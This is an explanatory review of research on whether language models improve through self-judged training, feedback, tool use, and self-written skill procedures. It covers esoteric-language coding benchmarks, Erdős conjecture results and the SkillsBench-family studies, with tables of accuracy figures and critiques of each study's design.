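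A Google Gemma model wrote several answers to each puzzle, judged each answer repeatedly and discarded those on which its verdicts were too divided. The researchers then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with true verdicts in place of the model's own. Training covered only puzzles with two or three people. The table shows the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model.

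| People in the puzzle | Before training | Own verdicts | True verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 62.0% | 70.9% | 78.4% |
| 4–5 | 31.0% | 45.4% | 52.7% |
| 6–8 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 21.4% |

The model gained more than half as much from training on its own verdicts as from training on true ones at every puzzle size, including sizes it had not trained on. The gap between the two grew when the researchers added a second stage of training on puzzles with four or five people. Accuracy on the largest puzzles reached 20.6% when this stage used the model's own verdicts and 29.8% when it used true ones.

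In another version, the model criticized and revised its answers, then trained on cases where it judged the original wrong and the revision right. The next table shows average accuracy across all puzzle sizes for three model sizes.

| Parameters | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revision | True verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
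| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The column for the model's own verdicts shows the result from the best of four settings for how decisive a verdict had to be. At 1 billion parameters, the other three settings made the model worse, and revision often turned correct answers into wrong ones. For the largest model, training on its own verdicts worked almost as well as training on true ones, but true verdicts added only 6.1 points, so there was little room for a difference.

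Accuracy per attempt rose after self-judged training, but pass@32 hardly changed, so Qi and colleagues see the gains as sharpening. The benefits were smaller outside the puzzles. After training on 20,000 more open-ended problems, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and did not improve on GSM8K.

### Small models that did improve

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have used similar methods to improve models with as few as 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. They suggest that the result depends heavily on the type of task and the model family.

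Size probably matters mainly because it affects how often a model is right. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model solved fewer than 8% of the puzzles, so most of the answers it had to judge were wrong. Qi and colleagues estimate that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% for self-judging to work on these puzzles. A smaller model that specializes in mathematics could easily exceed that on ordinary mathematics problems. The model's mistakes must also vary enough not to reinforce one another, since a misconception that affects many problems would push every update in the same wrong direction.

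Some of the reported successes may depend little on how well the model judges its own work. Several methods started from models without instruction training, which can gain accuracy just by learning to present answers in the required format. Qwen models have also improved after training on random rewards. A convincing test would therefore train the same model in three ways, using its own judgements, random rewards and true answers, and compare the results.

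The length of training matters too. In R-Zero, which Qi and colleagues cite among the methods that work in small models, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them, with the majority answer treated as correct. The first copy earns the most reward for questions on which about half of the second copy's answers agree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and later declined, so a four-round experiment would have shown only the improvement.

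Wang and colleagues propose a warning sign that can be measured without knowing the correct answers. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. When the difference is near zero, the new text contains little that the old text didn't. In the R-Zero run, this happened in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Because the measure detects novelty but not correctness, it could miss a model that keeps producing new mistakes.

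A collapsed model may be hard to recover. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, using majority reward and a bonus for exploration. In one version of the training, a bonus large enough to prevent collapse was too small to reverse it.

### Correction without training

A model can also try to correct an answer without changing its weights. Someone must identify the mistake, and the model must then use that information. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the first step as easy as they could. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake with access to the correct answer and often a full solution. Software hid the final answer if the explanation revealed it. The model then tried again, up to ten times in all.

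The researchers tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 on nine tasks. They compared each model's accuracy with the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback it received. Every model fell short of that level, and even the best were 15–25% below it on the 2024 AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. Most of the remaining errors came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback rather than from bad feedback.

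Detailed feedback still helped much more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. It raised the final AIME score of the strongest Llama model by 26.7 points to 73.3%, a difference of 8 problems out of 30. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, models told only that their answer was wrong often kept returning to one or two wrong choices, even though they could have found the right answer by trying each option in turn.

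Jiang and colleagues made the model's answers more random and rejected any it had already given. Both changes helped, but neither closed the gap. They also checked whether overconfidence or the familiarity of the subject matter could explain the gap, and found that neither did. The two Llama 4 models gained more from detailed feedback than the older Llama 3.3, so the problem may be smaller in current models.

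A model may succeed after several attempts just by trying again, so improvement alone doesn't prove that feedback helped. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects using 13 open-weight models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. A model retried without feedback, with its own feedback or with feedback from a teacher model. The table shows the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first and tenth attempts.

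| Task | Retrying | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Visual pattern puzzles | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

When models used their own feedback, most of the gain came from retrying, and the feedback itself added only 1.5 to 6 points. Feedback from the best teacher added 10 to 17 points over retrying, but the best teacher was chosen for each model after seeing the results, so a typical teacher would add somewhat less. The gain depended more on which model received the feedback than on which model gave it, which fits the difficulty that Jiang and colleagues observed.

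Even the results in the retrying column depended on outside help, because a checker ended each sequence as soon as an answer was correct. Without a checker, a model would have to determine when to stop, and might replace a correct answer with a wrong one. It would therefore probably do worse than the figures from Cupiał and colleagues.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested whether eight small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) could explain their own mistakes if they knew the correct answer. After a wrong answer, the model saw its reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint that did not reveal that answer. It then retried the question with only the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points across mathematics and logic tests. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or irrelevant statements.

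The hints may have contributed even less than that, because the main results don't include a comparison with plain retrying. If a model gets 60% of questions right at first and 10% of the rest right on a second try, its accuracy rises by 4 points without any hint. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when it has the correct answer is unlikely to correct itself without that answer. But a model might be able to repair its own solution even if it can't write a useful hint that doesn't give away the answer.

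## Tests of deployed systems on unfamiliar languages and unsolved problems

When software can report a model's mistakes, the model doesn't have to find them itself. For example, an interpreter, a program that runs code, shows what the model's program printed or where it crashed. Rare programming languages are a good test of how well a model uses this feedback. They involve familiar computing ideas, but the training data contains few programs written in them, so the model can't rely much on remembered code.

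Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, built a test from five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change their contents.
- Befunge-98 lays its commands out on a grid, and a program can run across it in any direction.
- Whitespace consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
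- Unlambda does everything by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs are plays in which the dialogue does the calculation.

In principle, all five languages can express any calculation that Python can. But GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. Companies also have little commercial reason to train models on these languages.

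### Writing a program in one response

The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program must pass six tests to count as correct. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. Five models then tried them in all five esoteric languages, for a total of 2,000 combinations of model, language and problem.

| What the models received | Solved, out of 2,000 |
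|---|---|
| Documentation for the language | 26 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 31 |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of interpreter feedback | 46 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best result in any one language, solving 9 of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with interpreter feedback. Leading models score 85–95% on standard Python tests.

The gain from examples was not statistically significant. The abstract of an earlier version of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training. The data do not establish this, because a modest gain is hard to detect on a test where models solve almost nothing. In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025), examples did raise accuracy in a language called Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to Pyth's resemblance to Python. If they are right, examples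 help most when they connect a new notation to one the model knows.

GPT-5.4 barely improved when given eight attempts per problem without feedback. It scored 8.8% in Befunge-98 and still solved nothing in Whitespace. Anyone who measured its coverage this way would conclude that it had little chance of solving these problems.

### The same problems with files and an interpreter

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) reports very different results for six coding agents on the same problems. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it edit files and run commands over many steps. The agents could run their programs any number of times and keep files from one problem to the next. They had three submissions per problem and learned only how many of the six hidden tests each submission passed.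 The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
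| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 failed every Whitespace problem when it had to write the program in one response, but solved all 80 when it worked as an agent. The weaker agents did much worse, even though all six agents had scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real Python projects.

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often used metaprogramming, which here meant writing a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly. In Brainfuck, a plus sign adds 1 to the current memory cell, and a full stop prints the character whose number is in that cell. H is number 72 and i is 105, so a program that prints "Hi" can consist of 72 plus signs, a full stop, 33 more plus signs and another full stop. It is easy to write a Python function that produces such code for any text.

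The advantage is greater for longer programs. Brainfuck has no named variables, so a programmer must remember what each cell contains and which cell is current. One wrong move can break the rest of the program. A Python generator can name the cells, track the current position and reuse tested code wherever the program has to print a number. On one problem, Opus first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator, which produced a 24,500-byte program that passed every test.

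Nobody had told the agents to write generators. When Sharma and colleagues banned them, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python. Without generators, GPT-5.4 still solved far more Brainfuck problems than the 5 it had solved in the earlier test with interpreter feedback, so being able to run and revise programs freely probably helped too.

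The researchers also tested whether weaker agents could use the strategy if given a description of it. They wrote advice based mainly on Opus's work, telling the agents to write a generator, build reusable parts and test them. In another condition, they also supplied working Python code for basic tasks such as managing memory cells and doing decimal arithmetic. This code contained no solutions to the test problems.

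| Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could therefore use the parts but could rarely build them, even after reading a description of the method. The supplied code covered much of the hardest part of the task. Haiku failed even with the code. It also solved about 4 problems regardless of how many times it could run the interpreter, which fits the earlier finding that the benefit of feedback depends heavily on the model receiving it.

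### Did the agents go beyond what they knew?

These results refute the claim that a model can write only the kinds of programs common in its training data, but they are compatible with the claim that it builds on skills it already has. Python and the algorithms that the problems require are common in training data. So is the idea of one program writing another, as a compiler does when it translates code. GPT-5.4 almost never produced a whole answer in one response, but it could carry out the parts and, with tools, put them together. This resembles the experiments in which models learned from reward to combine known functions, except that here the weights stayed fixed.

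The results also make pass@k harder to interpret as a measure of what a model can do, because coverage depends on the format of the attempt as well as on the weights. A model that fails thousands of times when it must write an answer in one go might succeed quickly if it can test a partial answer and keep notes.

The study can't show where the agents' skill came from. Their developers may have used a lot of reward training to teach them to write and debug code, and a test of the finished systems can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the original training text. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data of the strongest models, so they don't claim that the languages were entirely new to those models.

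### GPT-5 and the Idris compiler

An earlier study isolates the effect of feedback somewhat better because it varied the help given to a single model. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) tested GPT-5 on Idris, a rarely used programming language with an unusually strict compiler. A type in Idris can specify a precise fact, such as that a list has exactly five items, and the compiler rejects a program if it can't confirm that the types fit together.

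GPT-5 solved 22 of 56 Idris exercises from the teaching website Exercism on its first attempt. On the exercises that also existed in other languages, it solved 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang, which is less common than Python but much more common than Idris. The researchers then gave it several kinds of help with the exercises it had failed.

| Help | Total solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
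| None | 22 |
| Error messages from the website, one round | 27 |
| Error messages from the website, five rounds | 27 |
| Manual of common mistakes, written by GPT-5 from its own errors | 30 |
| Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler messages and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

(Some of the paper's counts disagree by one, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

The most successful method also allowed the most attempts, and it was not compared with 20 attempts without compiler messages. But five rounds of feedback from the website solved no more exercises than one round, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain. The compiler's messages identified the exact fault in the program, which a general manual could not do.

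Most of GPT-5's errors were in notation, such as undefined or ambiguous names. On the hardest exercises, it typically needed many rounds to produce a program that compiled, then only a few more to pass the tests. This suggests that it could usually work out a solution but had difficulty expressing it in Idris.

Li and Krishnamachari asked whether GPT-5 could learn a new language in this way, but this was learning only in a loose sense. The model's weights did not change, and the method corrected each program separately, so corrections to one exercise were not available for the next. Opus, by contrast, could reuse its helper files throughout a session. The researchers also point out that GPT-5's training data may have included solutions to some of the exercises.

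### Unsolved mathematics

A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, but it is easy to be wrong about which problems are unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

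Bloom later helped create a more careful test. He selected 68 conjectures that he considered difficult and important, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, so that a computer can check the result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results for five models. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

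Further attempts at the same conjectures, with larger budgets and varying software, show how much luck was involved. Including the official run, Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It resolved three more at least once each, succeeding in 4 of 10 attempts in total. All 172 attempts at the rest failed, but Astra usually made only two to five at each, too few to say much about any one conjecture. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

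Requiring a Lean proof makes the task harder than the mathematics alone. Epoch AI cites another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known theorem missing from Lean's library. A model could therefore have the right idea and still fail the test.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger set of results: 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organized into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems. These figures don't give a success rate, because a family can contain several results or several proofs of one result, and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

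Independent checking is at an early stage. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to decide whether that is the statement mathematicians cared about and whether the result is new. Proofs without a Lean version need expert readers. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it has revised 14 others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed its findings.

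Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides some outside support for part of the release. By 29 October, it listed 17 of its 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by OpenAI's manuscripts. It notes that the models it had tested had published knowledge cutoffs no later than June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68. The two conjectures that Astra resolved in the official run are therefore good evidence that a model can produce correct answers that were not in its training data.

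A new answer need not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, caution that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need time to tell such a change from a new idea. Their test also gave the models a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so some of the ideas could have come from those papers. But combining known ideas can be important research. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

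These results do not show whether reward training enabled the models to solve problems they could not solve before. Astra's success rate on a conjecture may have risen from zero or from one in a thousand, and the published results would look the same. To find out, someone would have to give the starting model many attempts at the same conjectures, with the same tools and a Lean checker, but OpenAI has not released that model or samples from it. Even with access, 1,000 attempts at a single conjecture could cost $300,000, at up to $300 each. If all of them failed, the starting model might still be able to solve the conjecture on rare occasions.

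## Whether procedures a model writes for itself raise or lower its accuracy

In the Brainfuck tests, files that researchers had prepared greatly improved the results of two weaker agents. People can't prepare files for every kind of task, so several groups have tested whether models can write useful ones for themselves.

These groups use the skill file, a format that Anthropic introduced and other companies have since adopted. Despite its name, it is a folder. It holds a document with a name, a one-line description and instructions, and may also hold scripts, templates or reference material. An agent typically sees the description first and opens the rest if the procedure looks relevant.

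*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) compares agents' accuracy on the same tasks with no procedure, a self-written one and a curated one. In one task, agents use river-flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a procedure, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The curated procedure named the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and listed the exact function calls. With it, agents passed 68.5% of the time. Because the method is standard, the models' training data probably included it, and the procedure may have helped mainly by directing the models to it.

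### Procedures written before any attempt

The current version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail. The test of self-written procedures covers three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent made three attempts per task under each condition.

Li and colleagues split the self-written condition into two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the task, inspects the task's files and writes one or more skill files, following a guide from Anthropic. Its prompt forbids solving the task. In the second session, a fresh copy of the agent attempts the task with the skill files but no memory of writing them.

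| Agent and model | No procedure | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Procedures that models wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while curated procedures raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. Li and colleagues also tested the curated procedures with 15 other combinations of model and software. The curated procedures raised the pass rate in all 18 combinations, and the average rose from 33.9% to 50.5%.

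Each pass rate in the table comes from about 260 attempts, which gives a margin of error of 5 or 6 points if the attempts are independent. They are not fully independent, because Codex and Gemini CLI wrote one set of files per task and used it for all three attempts. Any one agent's drop could therefore be partly due to chance, but all three agents are unlikely to have dropped this far by chance alone. A few of the attempts with self-written files are also missing from the data, but they could explain at most about 3 points of any drop.

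Li and colleagues disclose another flaw in the Claude Code comparison. They set the model's effort, which controls how much reasoning it does, to "max" for the self-written condition but only to "high" for the others. More effort usually helps, so the true loss may be larger than 8.1 points. But Claude Code wrote its files and attempted the task in a single run, and extra effort might make it more likely to use up the run on writing before it produces an answer, as it did on at least one task.

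The first version of the study, from February 2026, reported a much smaller loss. Across five combinations of model and software, self-written procedures lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points.

| Model | No procedure | Self-written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 21.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 15.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 11.0% |

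Most of that average comes from GPT-5.2. The four Claude models lost only about 0.3 points on average, so the early result is better evidence that self-written procedures made no difference than that they lowered accuracy.

Li and colleagues then revised the original set of 84 tasks, tested newer models, and changed the procedure for the self-written condition. In the first version, the agent wrote down what it thought it needed to know and went straight on to the task, so it still had everything it had learned while writing. In the current version, it attempts the task in a second session with only the files. This is a better test of whether a procedure is worth storing for later use, and probably a harsher one. But because the models and tasks changed too, comparing the two versions doesn't show how much of the larger loss comes from the new design.

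The first version goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that effective procedures require human expertise that models cannot reliably supply. People have usually done a job before they write a manual for it, but the models wrote their procedures before attempting the task or seeing any feedback from a checker, as Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026) object in *SkillEvolBench*.

### The advantages of the curated procedures

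The curated procedures also set a very high standard. According to *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, the people who contributed the tasks also wrote the procedures for them. One task asks how hedge funds' holdings changed between the second and third quarters of 2025, and its procedure includes a script that compares exactly those quarters. The script doesn't contain the answer, but its author clearly wrote it with this task in mind.

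In practice, an agent would often have to search for a procedure that someone else had written for a similar problem, so the critique suggests that the average gain from curated procedures may be an upper bound. It proposes that one person write the task and another, who knows only the general type of work, write the procedure. Li and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They rate their curated procedures at 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with an average of 6.2 for publicly shared ones, and call the benchmark an optimistic scenario.

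The gains also differ greatly between fields, and some of the largest come from very few tasks. In the first version, curated procedures added 51.9 points in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing, but only 4.5 in software engineering. The critique points out that healthcare had just two tasks and manufacturing had three. Every task also needed a result that a program could check, which excluded most work that depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a court would enforce a contract.

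Even these curated procedures lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks in the first version. In the current version, tasks with one to three procedures gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained almost nothing.

These criticisms mainly concern how much curated procedures helped. They do not explain why agents did worse with their own procedures than with none.

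### Writing procedures after a few attempts

Lei and colleagues tested whether experience would help. They built 30 families of six tasks each, and the tasks in a family share the same underlying method. In one family, the agent has to retrieve all the results from an online service that returns them a page at a time.

The agent first attempts three learning tasks. After an attempt, a separate language model call receives a summary of what the agent did and the checker's results and diagnostics. It can write a procedure, revise an existing one or leave it unchanged. The researchers then freeze the procedures and test the agent on the three other tasks in the family. One hides the need for the procedure inside a broader request, another offers a tempting shortcut that passes only superficial checks, and the third requires several procedures together.

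The table shows the average change in accuracy on these held-out tasks, compared with having no procedure, for ten models.

| Procedure | Change in points | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written before any attempt | −2.56 | 3 | 5 |
| Self-written after the first attempt, revised after failures | −2.56 | 1 | 8 |
| Self-written, updated after every attempt | +0.44 | 5 | 3 |
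| Curated, never revised | −2.44 | 2 | 7 |
| Curated, updated after every attempt | +0.78 | 4 | 3 |

Each condition had 900 held-out attempts, 90 for each model. The −2.56-point change is 23 fewer successes and the +0.44-point change is 4 more, so chance could account for much of either difference. The results are still evidence against a large benefit. If learning from three tasks had helped as much as the curated procedures did in SkillsBench, the models would have succeeded in about 150 more attempts.

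The curated procedures were no better here, but Lei and colleagues had deliberately limited each one to the basic method and left the agent to discover the complications. A procedure written or edited by people can therefore also do harm if it omits what later tasks require.

Lei and colleagues also had the agents retry the learning tasks. Procedures that the agents wrote and then revised after failures raised accuracy on those tasks by an average of 4 points but lowered it on the held-out tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 13.3 points on the learning tasks and lost 3.4 on the held-out ones. Testing the procedures only on the tasks that produced them would have made them appear effective.

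The most successful alternative was to show the agent condensed records of its earlier attempts at tasks in the same family instead of a procedure. Agents given these records solved 37.6% of the held-out tasks on average, about 3 percentage points more than with no help. The records seem to contain useful details that the models left out when they summarized them as general instructions.

### Much larger gains on tasks chosen for their difficulty

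In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much better results, even for procedures that a model wrote before attempting anything. They made several variants of each of 20 tasks, 17 of them adapted from SkillsBench, by changing the data, the numbers or the wording of the question. Six models wrote a procedure for each task after seeing one variant. A single agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted all 100 variants with each model's procedures.

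The researchers compared four ways of writing a procedure:

- **One pass.** The model writes the procedure without attempting the task.
- **Self-feedback.** The model tries the task with its procedure, reviews the attempt and revises the procedure once.
- **Teacher feedback.** After a failed attempt, the model asks questions of a teacher that has the human-written procedure but doesn't reveal it.
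- **Skill creator.** The model follows a structured process of analysing the task, writing the procedure and checking it with automated tools.

| Procedure | Accuracy, average over six writers |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| One pass | 30.4% |
| Self-feedback | 31.1% |
| Teacher feedback | 27.5% |
| Skill creator | 27.3% |
| Human-written | 74.5% |

The best single result, 38.8%, closed about 45% of the gap between no procedure and a human-written one. It came from procedures that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one pass for an agent that also used Sonnet. On average, one round of self-feedback added less than a point to the single-pass result.

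Accuracy was about the same on new variants as on the one the writer had seen. The procedures were therefore not overfitted to one example, at least when only the details of the task changed. Lei and colleagues also changed what the task required, which may explain why they found less transfer.

Single-pass procedures tripled accuracy in Zhong and colleagues' study but lowered it in SkillsBench. This difference is harder to explain because most of the study's tasks came from SkillsBench. The selection of tasks is probably part of the reason. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent usually failed without a procedure and could solve with a human-written one. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time can't do much worse with bad advice, but the agents in SkillsBench started between 36% and 47%. Failure to open the procedure files also contributed to the SkillsBench result, whereas Zhong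 and colleagues' agent opened about 71% of the single-pass procedures.

Self-written procedures also lowered accuracy on some tasks, which the averages don't show. The procedures helped a great deal on tasks with a fixed workflow, such as filling in court forms. In the group that included form-filling, the agent never succeeded without a procedure, and the four methods raised its accuracy to between 31% and 54%. But in a group of two other tasks, sorting messy files and simulating temperatures, all four methods lowered accuracy below the 16.7% the agent achieved without a procedure.

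More rounds of feedback helped only when the feedback contained something new. In a longer test with Sonnet, accuracy under self-feedback rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. With a teacher, it kept rising through the fourth round. Similarly, models that corrected single answers in other experiments gained little from their own comments. However, the longer test used only the three form-filling tasks. The teacher also had access to the human-written procedures, so its hints may have passed on much of their content.

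More examples did not help either. The agent's accuracy was 56.7% when Sonnet saw one variant of each of these three tasks before writing, 23.3% when it saw three, and 27.8% when it saw five. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model wrote broader but shallower instructions to cover all the variants. With so few tasks, the finding is tentative.

### Combining a large number of attempts

The studies so far gave the writer a handful of attempts at most. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, used far more. Their process has four steps:

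1. A model attempts half the tasks in a collection, and the researchers record which attempts succeed.
2. A writer, which may be the same model or another one, reads each attempt separately and notes what led to success or failure.
3. The writer merges these notes in groups, removing duplicates and settling conflicts, until it has one set, which it turns into a skill file.
4. The first model attempts the other half of the tasks with the file in its prompt.

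Huang and colleagues tested procedures written by five models and used by six models on five collections, running each of the 150 combinations three times. They put the procedure file in the prompt, so the results didn't depend on whether the model opened it. The procedures raised accuracy in 75% of the combinations and lowered it in 25%.

| Collection | Average change in points | Combinations that got worse |
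|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | +3.6 | 13% |
| Using software tools | +2.9 | 17% |
| Web search | +2.3 | 33% |
| Repairing software | +2.1 | 13% |
| Simulated household tasks | +0.5 | 47% |

In 25 of these 150 combinations, the model wrote its own procedure. Its accuracy rose in 19, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 1, with an average gain of about 2.4 points. The average gain across all 150 was 2.3 points, so the models got no particular benefit from writing their own procedures.

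Being good at a task also did not make a model good at explaining it. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on spreadsheets without a procedure, but its procedures helped less than those of the other four writers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, wrote the most helpful procedures, although its own accuracy was only 25%. Writing procedures may therefore need separate training or guidance. Huang and colleagues developed instructions for the writer based on what had made procedures useful, and report that these improved results in all their collections and made losses much rarer.

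This is the best evidence that experience can produce procedures that work on held-out tasks. But the effect is small, and the new tasks came from the same collections as the old ones, so a model might gain 2 or 3 points just by learning the quirks of a particular set of tools or the format a checker requires. That would help someone who uses the same tools every day, but it would not be a new general skill.

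### A system that maintains its own procedures

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable comparison with human work. The agent writes a procedure when it finds it needs one. If the procedure contains code, the agent can write tests for it and must repair any code that fails before storing the procedure. It also keeps notes on how each procedure performed and uses them when it returns to that procedure.

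Lin and colleagues tested the agent, which uses GPT-5.5, on 75 SkillsBench tasks. On the tasks that its own procedures covered, its accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 81.2% when it used human-written procedures for the same tasks. On all 75 tasks, the order was different:

| Procedure | Accuracy on all 75 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0% |
| Self-written | 53.4% |
| Human-written | 59.7% |

The two scores for self-written procedures, 85.2% and 53.4%, are consistent if the procedures covered 47 of the 75 tasks and the researchers counted the other 28 as failures. On that reading, the agent solved at most 74.9% of the 47 tasks without procedures, even if all its successes on the full set were among them. Its own procedures therefore added at least 10 percentage points on those tasks. But those tasks were easier than the rest. With human-written procedures, the agent solved 81.2% of them and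 only about 24% of the other 28.

Lin and colleagues also tested Codex with GPT-5.5 and found that its self-written procedures helped, whereas Li and colleagues found losses. The obvious difference is that the procedures in Lin and colleagues' experiment could draw on experience of doing the work. However, SkillsBench has only one version of each task, so a procedure that came from an attempt at a task was probably tested on that same task. Lei and colleagues also found gains under those conditions, but the gains disappeared on held-out tasks.

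Lin and colleagues also gave their agent's procedures to another agent, Hermes. Hermes solved 51.9% of the tasks with these procedures and 48.0% with human-written ones. This shows that the procedures were clear enough for a different agent to follow, but it isn't evidence that they would help with different tasks, because instructions that fit one task closely would also transfer well between agents.

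On Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, which includes new variants of each task, the agent reached 48.0% with its own procedures and 72.0% with human-written ones. Self-written procedures can therefore be useful on variants the agent has not seen, but they scored 24 points lower than human-written ones even though the agent tests and revises its work.

### Does experience make the difference?

Writing procedures too early probably doesn't fully explain the models' losses in SkillsBench. Lei and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues each directly compared early and later writing, and in both studies a small amount of experience made little difference.

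Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a large amount of experience may be more useful. But their main experiment does not include procedures written without experience, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the attempts and how much from having any reasonable instructions in the prompt.

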